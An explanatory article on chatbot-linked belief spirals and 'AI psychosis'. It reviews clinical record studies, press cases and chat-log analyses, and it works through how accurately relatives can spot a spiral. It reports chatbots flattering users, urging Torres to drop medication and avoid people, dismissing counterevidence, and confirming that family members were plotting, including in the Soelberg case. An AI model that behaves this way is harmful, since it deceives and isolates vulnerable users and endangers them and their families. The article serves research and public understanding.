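The San Francisco psychiatrist Keith Sakata's patients mostly told him about their chatbot use themselves, but he also relied on collateral information, or what other people tell clinicians about a patient. It came from families, housemates and the patients' outpatient clinicians, according to an article for physicians on the blog Awesome Capital (2025).

Several of Sakata's patients appeared to get worse over a few days of sustained chatbot use. Other people's accounts are especially valuable for dating the onset, because someone who has lost insight cannot easily say when the illness began. A housemate may remember that the patient was fine on Sunday. The patients also had other troubles in the days before, including stress, poor sleep and isolation, and some had recently lost a job or used alcohol or stimulants. Sakata was summarizing his cases for journalists,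 so his account does not show how much he learned from housemates or how often they had tried to get help.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the Vanderbilt records study, found 73 people with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI in their notes. Of these, 28 had AI psychosis, 28 only had delusions about AI, and 17 had used chatbots in ordinary ways, such as finding recipes. The share in a first psychotic episode was 60.7% (17 patients) in the AI psychosis group, 28.5% among people who only had delusions about AI, and 17.6% among the ordinary users.

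However, 24 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis had a history of outpatient treatment, so at least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients must have had one. Bergson and colleagues do not say what the earlier treatment was for. If it was for depression or anxiety, a family could easily have mistaken the first signs of psychosis for the old problem coming back.

The 60.7% figure may be somewhat too high. A chatbot's role was counted only if someone mentioned it and a clinician wrote it down, and clinicians may look harder for a trigger when a patient becomes psychotic for the first time than when someone with long-standing schizophrenia relapses. Bergson and colleagues warn of this general kind of bias. They do not report who first noticed that the patients were ill. A search of Danish psychiatric records, which Abesadze and colleagues summarise, found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed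 them, but it did not systematically measure how long or how intensely they had used chatbots.

### Why families find a first episode hard to recognise

Families facing a first psychotic episode have no earlier one to help them recognise it, and the illness often begins at an age when people are changing anyway. The years from 18 to 21 are among the peak years for onset, and 22% of Americans of that age already use generative AI for mental health advice, according to Gavin, in *AI and psychosis*. A student who goes quiet and spends the evening confiding in a chatbot may not look very different from other students. One mother whom Tanskanen and colleagues interviewed in London described her son's behaviour to other people, who told her he sounded like a normal teenager.

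Psychiatrists measure the resulting delay as the duration of untreated psychosis, the time from the start of psychosis to the start of treatment. Its worldwide median is 14 weeks, according to the meta-analysis *What is the duration of untreated psychosis worldwide?* (2024).

Relatives often help end the delay before psychosis is treated. *Granular analysis of pathways to care and durations of untreated psychosis* (Mathis, Ferrara and colleagues, 2022) traced every step that 156 young patients took to reach a specialist clinic in New Haven, Connecticut. Family members had helped seek care for 77.6% of them at some point. Police were involved in 40% of cases, and 40% of patients had sought help themselves at least once. Teachers and school counsellors were involved in only 6.4% of cases.

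In the same study, the median patient waited 21.5 days from the onset of psychosis until anyone, including the patient, first sought help, and 52 days until the first antipsychotic prescription. Of all the patients' days between onset and that prescription, about two-thirds passed before anyone sought help. Once relatives stepped in, the next contact usually followed on the same day. The families' main difficulty therefore seems to have been recognising that they needed to act.

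These figures don't apply directly to belief spirals. Mathis and colleagues studied people aged 16 to 35 with schizophrenia-type disorders, while many of the chatbot cases look more like mania. The study also took place during a local campaign for earlier detection, which may have shortened the delays. Although 88% of the New Haven patients lived with family, only two of the 156 lived with a spouse or partner, so the study provides almost no evidence about how quickly a husband or wife would act.

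Families are responsible for only part of the delay, because a relative who notices early may still have to convince several professionals. The systematic review *Pathways to mental health services for young people* found ten studies of first-episode psychosis that separately measured the time before first contact and the time from that contact to treatment. The wait after first contact was longer in six studies, shorter in three and equal in one. In New Haven, patients had 228 contacts with clinicians before their first antipsychotic, and Mathis and colleagues infer that those clinicians had not recognised the psychosis.

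Families often seek help only in a crisis. Five of the nine carers in the London interviews said nobody had sought help until things reached a crisis point. Six did not know enough about mental health services to be sure where to go. In the Canadian interviews by Carley and colleagues, one relative described spending all night trying to get a young woman to sleep, then calling an ambulance when she ran outside at seven in the morning. Relatives may also recognise trouble without thinking of it as illness. In *Pathways to psychiatric care in Debre Berhan, Ethiopia*, families started the search for care in most cases, but 63.4% of the patients went to a religious healer first. A family that hears about a spiritual awakening may likewise look for a spiritual explanation.

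*Associations between rural/urban status, duration of untreated psychosis and mode of onset*, a study of patient records in the East of England, found a median delay before treatment of 17 days when psychosis came on suddenly and 619.5 days, or about 20 months, when it came on gradually. Three of the six chatbot patients became visibly ill within about a week, and Sakata describes a similar pace. The relatives of those three had the easier task, because a person who has not slept for six nights is hard to overlook. The software developer's husband faced something closer to a gradual onset.

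Even a few weeks without treatment may matter. *The clinical significance of duration of untreated psychosis* (2020), a review of earlier meta-analyses, found that patients who went untreated for four weeks had symptoms more than 20% more severe at follow-up than patients who went untreated for one week. Part of that difference may arise because illnesses that develop slowly also tend to be harder to treat, but the finding is still a good reason for a family not to wait until they are certain.

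### Spirals that never reach a clinic

If a sister talks her brother out of a belief spiral in its second week, no doctor writes a case report about it. The published cases are therefore those in which early help never came or didn't work, so they may make friends and family look less effective than they are. This distortion could be large, because only about a fifth of the second-hand reports in the Human Line Project's survey mentioned a hospital admission, though all described some kind of harm.

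Like the survey, the cases also leave out people whom nobody noticed, which makes close contacts look better at detecting spirals than they are. Nobody knows which group is larger, so case reports cannot show what share of spirals relatives catch. They also cannot show how often relatives worry about somebody who turns out to be well.

Slow spirals are probably the most under-represented. Clinicians recorded the chatbot interactions of 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, and the search of patient notes ended about 23 months later, in April 2026. If gradual belief spirals take as long to reach treatment as other gradual psychosis, about 20 months, many that began in 2025 would not yet have reached treatment when the search ended.

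## How a spiral turns the user away from people who doubt it

A relative who recognises a belief spiral can do little if the user no longer takes them seriously. Published accounts suggest that close contacts lose their influence gradually. The user spends less time with other people, and the chatbot supplies reasons why those people don't understand. When friends and family object, the user takes the objections to the chatbot and comes back with answers. In the worst cases, the user decides that friends and family are part of a plot. Nobody has followed a group of users closely enough to show that these stages usually happen in this order, and some people seem to skip several of them.

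Eugene Torres went through much of this in about a week. The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025) describes him as a 42-year-old Manhattan accountant who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he asked it about the theory that reality is a simulation, and he soon believed he was trapped in a false universe. According to a New York Times report excerpted in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine, and have "minimal interaction" with people. He did as it said and cut ties with his friends and family. He and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might explain it. He was still going to work, so his colleagues may have been the only people who saw him regularly.

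### Less time with other people

The busiest user in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied exchanged 121,415 messages with chatbots over 583 days, or about 208 a day counting both sides. Another had a single conversation of 5,067 messages. Nobody can talk that much without giving something up, but the logs don't show whether these users gave up time with other people.

Sixteen of the 19 users in the study told the chatbot at least five times that they felt alone, misunderstood or cut off. This is one of the study's more reliable findings, because the automated label matched human judgement in 19 of the 20 messages the researchers checked. But the users may have been lonely before they started using a chatbot, and the study could not test whether heavy use made them lonelier.

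After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was, on average, more than twice as long as it was after other messages at the same relative point. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. Romantic talk may prolong conversations, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to talk romantically.

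Users in a spiral usually drift from practical tasks to personal matters in their chats. A friend who used to hear about a user's problems may then hear much less, and so have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. Some of the nine people whom Yang and colleagues interviewed came to treat the chatbot as an "intellectual authority", and some reported strained relationships.

Most heavy users still have some support from other people, though. Sharma and colleagues looked at 3,850 conversations in which users seemed moderately or severely dependent on Claude. They estimate that in about a quarter of these, the user's other support was absent, estranged or rejected, and that in most, the user had partial support and was using Claude to fill the gaps. These estimates rest on single conversations, so some users may have had friends or relatives they didn't mention.

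### Why nobody else seems to understand

Chatbots in these logs often told users that they had a connection nobody else could match. Moore and colleagues counted a message of this kind only if it explicitly compared the chatbot with other people, as in "Even if no one else listens, I will keep speaking that truth". They found at least five such messages in 17 of the 19 logs, and in the average log these made up nearly 8% of the chatbot's messages. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they confirmed only seven of the 11 messages that the software had flagged, so the true share is probably lower, though the logs would still contain thousands of them.

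A message like this is likely to change how the user hears their family, even though it does not criticise them. If a husband says he can't follow the theory, the user is likely to take this as confirmation that only the chatbot can.

Chatbots also make confident claims about people they know only from the user's account. Sharma and colleagues examined 7,200 conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, and the distortion most often concerned what somebody else thought or felt. To protect privacy, they used software to group similar conversations and a language model to summarise each group. The phrases quoted in the summaries illustrate a pattern and are not verbatim.

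In one group of conversations, about unhappy marriages, Claude told users that their spouses were abusive or manipulative, using phrases such as "100% certain" and "textbook abuse". When some users pushed back by adding context or admitting to mixed feelings, Claude typically treated this as a sign that they were minimising the abuse. Some of those spouses probably were abusive, and their partners may badly need to hear it. But Claude had heard only the user's side, and it explained away both the user's second thoughts and the spouse's good points.

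By the autumn of 2024, Duncan, whose story Futurism reported, felt that "no one understood me except my AI". That November he began to withdraw from his friends and family. By his account, the decisions to cut them off were his own and ChatGPT encouraged them, whereas it gave Torres a direct instruction.

The evidence that chatbots tell deluded users to avoid people in general comes only from press accounts like these. Moore and colleagues had no label for such advice. Sharma and colleagues found Claude telling users to leave or block a particular partner, but that advice is narrower, and most of those users may not have been in a spiral.

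### Taking objections to the chatbot

The clearest example of a chatbot countering what a user's friends say comes from one of the 19 logs. The user gave the chatbot evidence against AI sentience, including articles and accounts from people the user knew. The chatbot dismissed all of it and then persuaded the user that the user was in danger for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress".

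It is hard to say how common this is. Moore and colleagues' software flagged 6,145 messages, spread across most of the logs, in which a chatbot explained away counterevidence. But when the researchers checked 20 messages for this label, none struck most of the human raters as a clear case, so the count is close to useless as an estimate. The single example is better evidence, because the researchers read the log and described what happened in it.

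The Stanford interviews offer similar evidence. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), a poster on the nine interviews, lists the rejection of concerns from other people, including family members, as a theme, but does not say how many participants described it. Many of the people who gave their logs to Moore and colleagues were also interviewed, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if their participants did not overlap. One participant had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral, which suggests that users may take their doubts about the chatbot to the chatbot itself.

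A user can also answer a relative's objection with a reply the chatbot wrote. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 instances in which users sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many users regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". These cases mostly involved quarrels and romances, not belief spirals, but someone in a spiral could do the same. If a sister sends a worried text and receives a long, calm rebuttal, ChatGPT may have written it without her knowing.

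A friend or relative who doubts the user's beliefs may get one difficult conversation a week, while the user can go over everything that person said with the chatbot for as long as they like afterwards.

### When relatives become suspects

Etienne Brisson started the Human Line Project after a relative's spiral. Patriquin (2025), in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*, reports that the relative emailed his family in March 2025 to say he had developed a sentient AI called AlisS that was capable of love. Within a week he had cut off everyone except Brisson, whom he hoped to recruit to the AlisS project. He was well educated and had no history of mental illness.

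Brisson's mother called the police, who found that the man seemed not to have eaten or slept in days and took him to a psychiatric hospital. From there he wrote to AlisS that he would be locked in for 21 days. Although his family had probably got him out of serious danger, the chatbot replied that he had spoken the truth and that "they didn't hear you. It's not fair". He went home in mid-April and now accepts that the chatbot caused his psychosis, though he still uses ChatGPT occasionally.

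In other conversations, users come to believe that their relatives are plotting against them. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of severe cases in which Claude confirmed, over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, that family members, colleagues, intelligence services or criminals were persecuting the user. It treated technical glitches and coincidences of timing as proof. Users asked questions such as "am I crazy?" and took each confirmation as further evidence, until everything that happened seemed to fit the plot. Someone who reasons this way can treat a mother's denial as part of the plot too.

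In a less extreme group of conversations, about ordinary family conflict, Claude called parents and other relatives toxic or narcissistic and told users they owed these relatives nothing. Many users based decisions about cutting off contact on what Claude said. This can happen without any delusion, and in some families cutting contact may be the right decision. But if the user is also in a spiral, it removes someone who might have warned them about it.

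Moore and colleagues had no label for relatives as enemies either. Three of their 19 users felt watched, but the enemy identified in the summaries, if there is one, is usually an AI company. The best-known evidence of chatbots turning a deluded user against a particular relative again comes from the press.

WIRED reported that a mother in Utah complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 about her son, who was having a delusional breakdown. She said ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. This is only her account, and no transcript has been published to check it against. If it is accurate, the chatbot was encouraging him to stop his treatment and to distrust the people most likely to notice if he did.

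In the most serious case, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology manager, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself at their Connecticut home in August 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had come to suspect her of spying on him and that ChatGPT had repeatedly supported his suspicions. When she got angry at him for switching off a printer they shared, the chatbot suggested that she might be protecting a surveillance device. He had a long history of psychological problems, and nobody can know whether he would have killed her without the chatbot. But the case is a reason to treat any suspicion of a relative as a possible danger to that relative.

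### A model of how agreement hardens a belief

Even a person who is neither ill nor careless might fall for a chatbot's agreement. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (February 2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues present a mathematical model in which a simulated user spirals even though she is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

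The model concerns a single question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts out 50% confident in each. In each round, she states one answer, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot privately looks at two relevant facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one of them. She then updates her belief.

An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the user's belief in the answer she just gave, even if it has to make something up. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

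Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They became significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and happened in half of the conversations when all replies were. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer. Comparing it with the sycophantic chatbot separates the effect of agreement from the effect of false information.

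#### Why true statements are not enough

The researchers then prevented the chatbot from saying anything false, though it could still choose which of the two facts to report. Spirals became less common but did not disappear.

The reason follows from the paper's settings. If the user has just stated the false answer, an impartial chatbot would report a fact supporting it 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of the two facts supports it, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). If she states the true answer instead, the sycophantic chatbot reports a fact supporting the false one only when both facts do, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Every reported fact is true, but she assumes the chatbot picked it at random when it was picked to agree with her.

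The facts she hears therefore depend on what she already believes. If every reply is sycophantic, the tipping point is about 71% confidence in the false answer. Above it, more than half of the facts she hears will support that answer, so her confidence tends to keep growing. An impartial chatbot has no tipping point, because 60% of the facts it reports will favour the truth however confident she is in the false answer, so her confidence in that answer tends to fall.

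Warning the user about sycophancy helps, but it doesn't fully prevent spirals either. The researchers also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be flattering her and tries to work out how often it does so. She spiralled much less, but with a chatbot that could make things up, her risk was still clearly raised when 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic. Her risk fell when the share was higher, because constant flattery is easy to detect. A chatbot restricted to true statements was more dangerous to her than one that could lie, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

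According to Chandra and colleagues, two real users, Torres and Allan Brooks, similarly came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them but carried on.

The model leaves out loneliness, lost sleep and affection for the chatbot, and its user starts with an open mind on a question that has only two answers. It shows that agreement alone can produce a spiral, but not that agreement produced the reported ones. It also leaves out friends and relatives, so it cannot show what happens when someone else disagrees.

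### What a friend's doubt is worth

A simpler calculation can add a friend. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that he has made a great discovery, which is odds of 1 to 99. His chatbot endorses the idea five times. He assumes that each endorsement is three times as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. Together, the five endorsements multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which brings them to 243 to 99, a probability of about 71%.

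Then a friend who knows the subject tells him the idea is nonsense. If he thinks the friend would be ten times as likely to object to a false idea as to a true one, the odds fall tenfold and his confidence drops to about 20%, reversing much of the chatbot's effect.

But suppose the chatbot has persuaded him that his friend is jealous, or cannot accept new ideas, and would have objected whether or not the idea was right. The objection then gives him no evidence about the idea, and he stays at 71%. If he also believes that important discoveries always provoke resistance, he may even take the objection as evidence for the idea.

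| What happens after the five endorsements | His confidence |
|---|---|
| Nobody objects | 71% |
| The friend objects, and he counts it tenfold against the idea | 20% |
| The friend objects with the same effect, then the chatbot endorses the idea twice more | 69% |
| The friend objects, but he thinks the friend would have objected either way | 71% |
| The friend objects, and he thinks objections are twice as likely if the idea is true | 83% |

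It makes sense to ignore someone who would say the same thing whatever the facts were. The man's mistake is to apply this rule to his friend but not to his chatbot. If the chatbot would have endorsed almost anything he proposed, its five endorsements are almost no evidence, and he should still be only about 1% confident in his idea.

He may sometimes be right about the friend, too. If a father has mocked all of his son's plans, the son learns little when his father mocks this one, even if the father is right this time. Doubts from a friend who welcomed his earlier ideas are much harder to explain away.

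The calculation applies only while the belief can still change. Once it has become a fixed delusion, no friend's objection would count tenfold against it. Until then, a friend who speaks up before the chatbot has given the user reasons to dismiss them has much more influence than one who says the same thing a month later. A single conversation may still not be enough, because in the example two more endorsements almost cancel it.

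### Chatbots that send users to other people

Not all chatbots isolate their users, and some urge them to talk to someone else. *Lost in Delusion* also tested six models in 4,200 simulated conversations with users in growing distress. Some of these users also held a delusion, such as believing that the AI was sentient or that they had a spiritual mission. With the standard instructions, fewer than 5% of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to the deluded users confirmed the delusion to any degree. The figure was 41% for the larger of Meta's two Llama models in the test and between 53% and 61% for three smaller models that anyone can download.

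The researchers also scored whether a reply directed the user towards professional, medical, psychological or social support. Some models did this up to 4.5 times less often when the user was deluded than when the user was equally distressed but not deluded. Because the score combines professional help with social support, it does not show how often a chatbot recommended talking to friends or family. The conversations were only 16 turns long, while many real spirals run to thousands of messages.

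Most of the evidence of isolation comes from older models. In Moore and colleagues' logs, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, and Brisson's relative, Torres and Duncan all used ChatGPT in 2024 or the first half of 2025. Someone who starts using a leading commercial chatbot now may get less encouragement to ignore their family.

Users in a spiral may ignore their family even when the AI encourages them to seek help elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues describe heavily dependent users who avoided other sources of help that Claude recommended. In another group of conversations, users in a suicidal crisis refused to contact a helpline or anyone they knew, and some angrily told Claude to stop suggesting it.

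## How often a relative's alarm would be right

Some of the relatives whom users ignore will be mistaken. A mother may raise a false alarm by taking her son's new hobby for a delusion. Another may miss a case, noticing nothing until her son is in hospital. The weight a warning deserves depends on its positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct. This share will be higher for an observant relative, but it depends even more on how common spirals are in the group under suspicion.

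### One check, two groups

Suppose, for illustration, that a check for belief spirals catches 80% of the people who are in one and wrongly flags 2% of those who are not. The check could be a questionnaire, a piece of software or a sister's judgement. Suppose also that we use it on two groups. In the first, 0.07% of people are in a spiral, a figure borrowed from OpenAI's estimate of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The second contains only people who already worry someone close to them, and 10% of them are in a spiral.

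| | A million ordinary users | 1,000 people who already worry someone |
|---|---|---|
| In a spiral | 700 | 100 |
| Caught | 560 | 80 |
| Missed | 140 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 19,986 | 18 |
| Share of alarms that are right | About 3% | About 82% |

The check is equally good in both groups. But the first group has more than 1,400 healthy people for every person in a spiral, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

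A relative who became worried after seeing something, such as a brother who had stopped sleeping, is dealing with the second group. A relative who reads a news story and then checks every ChatGPT user in the family against a list of signs is dealing with a group closer to the first.

The 82% figure is probably too high. People who already worry someone are likely to include many who look unwell for other reasons, such as a sleepless student or a recent religious convert. If the check wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy people in this group, only 31% of its alarms would be right. The check also misses spirals that worry nobody. If only half of all spirals worry someone, a check that catches 80% of those catches 40% of all spirals.

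A company that scans all its users is working with the first group. To get half of its alarms right while catching 80% of spirals, it could wrongly flag no more than about one healthy user in 1,800. Repeating the scan makes this harder. If the software wrongly flagged 2% of healthy users each week, and its errors were independent from week to week, it would flag about 65% of them at least once in a year. The real figure would probably be lower, because the software would tend to flag the same people repeatedly.

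A second check helps a lot. Suppose the company rechecks everyone it flagged, using a different method that is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes. That leaves 448 true cases and about 400 false alarms, so 53% of the remaining alarms are right, but the second check also misses 112 more true cases. A sister can do something similar by asking a friend who has seen her brother separately. The friend's opinion is much less useful if the sister shares her suspicion first.

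How accurate an alarm needs to be also depends on how the relative responds to it. Asking a brother how he is sleeping does little harm even if the worry is wrong nine times out of ten, but calling the police over such an unreliable worry could do a lot of harm.

### What studies of relapse found

Nobody appears to have measured how accurately relatives detect belief spirals. The nearest evidence comes from families and clinicians watching for relapse in people who have had psychosis. Researchers describe the accuracy of the warning signs by their sensitivity, the share of relapses they predict, and their specificity, the share of people without a relapse who don't show the signs. The check in the example has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%.

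Real warning signs are much less accurate. *Assessing early signs of relapse in psychosis* (Eisner, Drake and Barrowclough, 2013) reviewed 11 studies that followed patients over time. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 80%, with a median of 61%, and specificity from 38% to 100%, with a median of 81%. A larger update, *Systematic review of early warning signs of relapse and behavioural antecedents* (Gleeson, McGuckian and colleagues, 2023), pooled the available results and found a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 64%.

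Parents did somewhat better in *Cutting a Long Story Short*, a study of young children's mental health. A single question to parents had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 87% to 88%, judged against a computer-predicted diagnosis. The next table shows what these figures would mean for belief spirals, although nobody has shown that they apply.

| Accuracy borrowed from | Alarms right if 0.07% are in a spiral | If 10% are | If 50% are |
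|---|---|---|---|
| The illustrative check | 3% | 82% | 98% |
| One question to parents | 0.4% | 37% | 84% |
| Relapse signs, medians in Eisner and colleagues | 0.2% | 26% | 76% |
| Relapse signs, pooled by Gleeson and colleagues | 0.1% | 18% | 66% |

At realistic levels of accuracy, most alarms would be wrong even for people whom someone is already worried about, unless much more than one in ten of them were in a spiral. The relapse studies are closer to the last column, because about half of the patients in several of them relapsed.

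Automated monitoring has the same difficulty. One study cited by Gleeson and colleagues combined patients' answers to frequent surveys on their phones with data the phones collected in the background, and reached 89% sensitivity and 75% specificity. If the same system scanned a population in which 0.07% were ill, about one alarm in 400 would be right.

#### Relatives and patients compared

Few studies compare what patients and relatives notice. In *Predicting relapse in schizophrenia*, Birchwood, Smith and colleagues (1989) designed a scale on which patients rated their own symptoms and an observer, such as a relative, rated the patient's behaviour. They reported an overall accuracy of 79% and found that observers' reports compensated for some patients' loss of insight.

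The 79% comes from only 19 patients, eight of whom relapsed. According to the figures in the 2013 review, flagging any increase in the score caught only four of the eight relapses but raised no false alarms, so 15 of the 19 predictions were correct. Birchwood and colleagues chose a different cut-off after seeing the results. It caught five of the relapses but wrongly flagged two of the other 11 patients. Both rules combine the patients' ratings with the observers', so they don't show how well relatives would do alone.

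Relatives seem to notice something before most relapses. For *Relapse in schizophrenia* (1980), Herz and Melville interviewed 145 patients and 80 family members, most of whom had been aware of early signs such as poor sleep, poor concentration and low mood. *The nature of relapse in schizophrenia*, a later review by Emsley, Chiliza and colleagues (2013), reports that 68% of those family members and about half of the patients put the gap between the first noticeable symptoms and the relapse at a week or more. But these people were looking back, and a father who remembers that his daughter slept badly before her relapse may have forgotten the other times she slept badly and did not relapse.

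The warning period may also be short. In research by Emsley and colleagues, carers estimated an average of about 16 days between the first recognisable symptoms and the return of psychosis, and several patients relapsed within days. A parent who phones once a month could easily miss symptoms that a housemate would have time to act on. Eisner and colleagues estimate that monthly clinic assessments would detect between a quarter and half of early-sign episodes too late.

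*Effective Mental Health Screening in Adolescents* found that parents' reports predicted mental disorder in 11- to 17-year-olds better than the adolescents' own reports, and that combining the two generally worked best. *Are informants required to obtain valid ratings* compared psychosis ratings of adult patients made with and without information from someone who knew the patient. In just over half of cases, that person was a partner, parent or friend. The extra information raised ratings by a statistically significant amount on 10 of the 12 symptoms for which raters are supposed to use it. The result for grandiosity narrowly missed significance, perhaps because grandiose patients readily reveal it to the interviewer themselves.

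#### Which signs are worth most

Signs such as tension, low mood and poor sleep did not predict relapse well on their own. The lowest sensitivity in the 2013 review, 10%, came from a study that used only such signs. Studies that also counted mild psychotic symptoms, such as unusual suspicion, generally predicted relapse better. By analogy, a husband should probably worry more about lost sleep combined with a strange new belief than about lost sleep alone.

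People also differ widely in how they become ill. Eisner, Drake and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing early signs and basic symptoms as methods for predicting psychotic relapse*, interviewed 23 patients who had recently relapsed. The patients described 79 different experiences before relapse, most of which came up in only one or two interviews. Relatives can learn a person's pattern from an earlier episode, but not when the spiral is the first, so untrained relatives may do worse than the relapse studies suggest. However, some signs of a spiral, such as a claim to have discovered the secret of the universe, are easier to notice than a slight drop in concentration.

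Some of the false alarms in these studies may have been correct. In a few studies, doctors gave patients extra medication when early signs appeared. Eisner and colleagues point out that this probably prevented some relapses, so the researchers counted correct warnings as wrong predictions. Similarly, a woman who persuades her brother to put his phone away and sleep for three nights may never find out whether she stopped a spiral or worried about nothing.

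### What relatives can mistake for a spiral

Heavy or unusual chatbot use is often harmless. Brooks used chatbots for a couple of years before his spiral. He asked ChatGPT for recipes, confided in it about his divorce, and once asked whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. A friend might have been right to think it unhealthy to discuss a divorce with a machine, but a warning about a spiral would have been a false alarm until May 2025. Users in Morrin and colleagues' survey reported a median of 12 months of chatbot use but only three months of symptoms. Only 17 users gave the length of their symptoms, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many had used a chatbot for some time before their symptoms began.

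Religious and political disagreements are harder to tell apart from delusion. In the same survey, relatives and friends reported conspiracy beliefs in 14.4% of cases, compared with 4.2% in users' own reports. Relatives and friends may have recognised delusions that the users could not see, but some may have been describing politics they disliked. Religious themes were about equally common in both groups' reports.

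Even trained raters agree much more on some signs than on others. Morrin and colleagues' raters initially had a kappa of 0.80 for lost sleep, 0.64 for grandiose beliefs and only 0.46 for mystical beliefs about technology. They were reading reports, not observing people, but the pattern is probably similar for relatives. Two sisters are more likely to agree that their brother was awake all night than that his spirituality has become an illness.

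Marital conflict can distort both sides' accounts. A parent in a custody dispute benefits if the court thinks the other parent is deluded. Besides the divorces, five of the survey's second-hand reports mention a loss of child custody, and nobody verified any of these accounts. Most may well be accurate, since a spiral can easily end a marriage. But a clinician or friend who hears one should give more weight to facts that someone else can confirm, such as missed work or emptied savings, than to one spouse's opinion of the other's beliefs.

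The chatbot may also be reinforcing one side of the quarrel. In The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, Brooks describes three kinds of delusion in his support group: scientific, spiritual and persecutory. In the persecutory kind, chatbots back the user in a personal conflict. A wife who says ChatGPT has turned her husband against her could therefore be describing a spiral, an ordinary failing marriage, or both.

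### Allan Brooks's friends and his brother

Friends can also miss a spiral because they come to believe in it. Brooks's spiral began with a question about pi, from which he and ChatGPT developed "chronoarithmics", a supposed new mathematics in which numbers change over time. He spent about 300 hours on it over 21 days. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* (2025), a republished New York Times investigation.

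*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks also sent screenshots to four old friends, whose immediate enthusiasm encouraged him. Louis, his best friend of 20 years, replied, "You might be onto something!" When Brooks later sent him a picture of a force-field vest that ChatGPT had designed, Louis said it would be amazing.

DT Next reports that Louis and other friends were drawn into the delusion, and Louis's own account largely supports this. He said he had been a little jealous of Brooks and had followed each day's developments like a television series, even though he knew Brooks had an unhealthy obsession. ChatGPT had also drawn up business plans that included jobs for the friends, so they had something to gain. It is less clear how firmly the others believed, since DT Next describes them as both excited and concerned.

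Brooks's older brother, by contrast, was shocked when he visited and told Brooks to snap out of it. Brooks then told ChatGPT that his brother suspected mania with delusions of grandeur, and that he himself was now "downplaying it to him". Brooks's colleagues had started asking questions as his work slipped, and his 13-year-old son had noticed how withdrawn he was.

The friends were responding largely to the ideas, which they saw in polished screenshots. The brother and the son saw a man who was barely eating, sleeping badly and spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT. This is only one case, and Louis also knew about the obsession. But it suggests that someone who cannot judge the mathematics should pay more attention to how the person is living. It also shows why four opinions may be worth little more than one, because the friends had all seen the same screenshots and none of them appears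 to have had the expertise to find the errors.

The brother was right that the discovery was false and that Brooks was in trouble. Whether he was right about mania is disputed. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional, but began seeing him only in July, after the belief had collapsed.

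Researchers would have to agree on who was really in a spiral before they could measure relatives' accuracy, but even the survey's clinicians often disagreed about who was deluded.

### Why "I solved an open problem with AI" means less than it did

In May 2025, a recruiter who had not finished high school and claimed a mathematical breakthrough with ChatGPT was almost certainly wrong. A similar claim in late 2026 is still likely to be wrong, but this is much less certain, because people have since used AI to solve problems that specialists had failed to solve.

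One example is the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it. A stranger who produced it could therefore have sounded deluded but been proved right within minutes.

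Historical ciphers are closer to what an amateur might attempt at home. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026) reported that engineer Carter Church had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode, in six hours, an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September.

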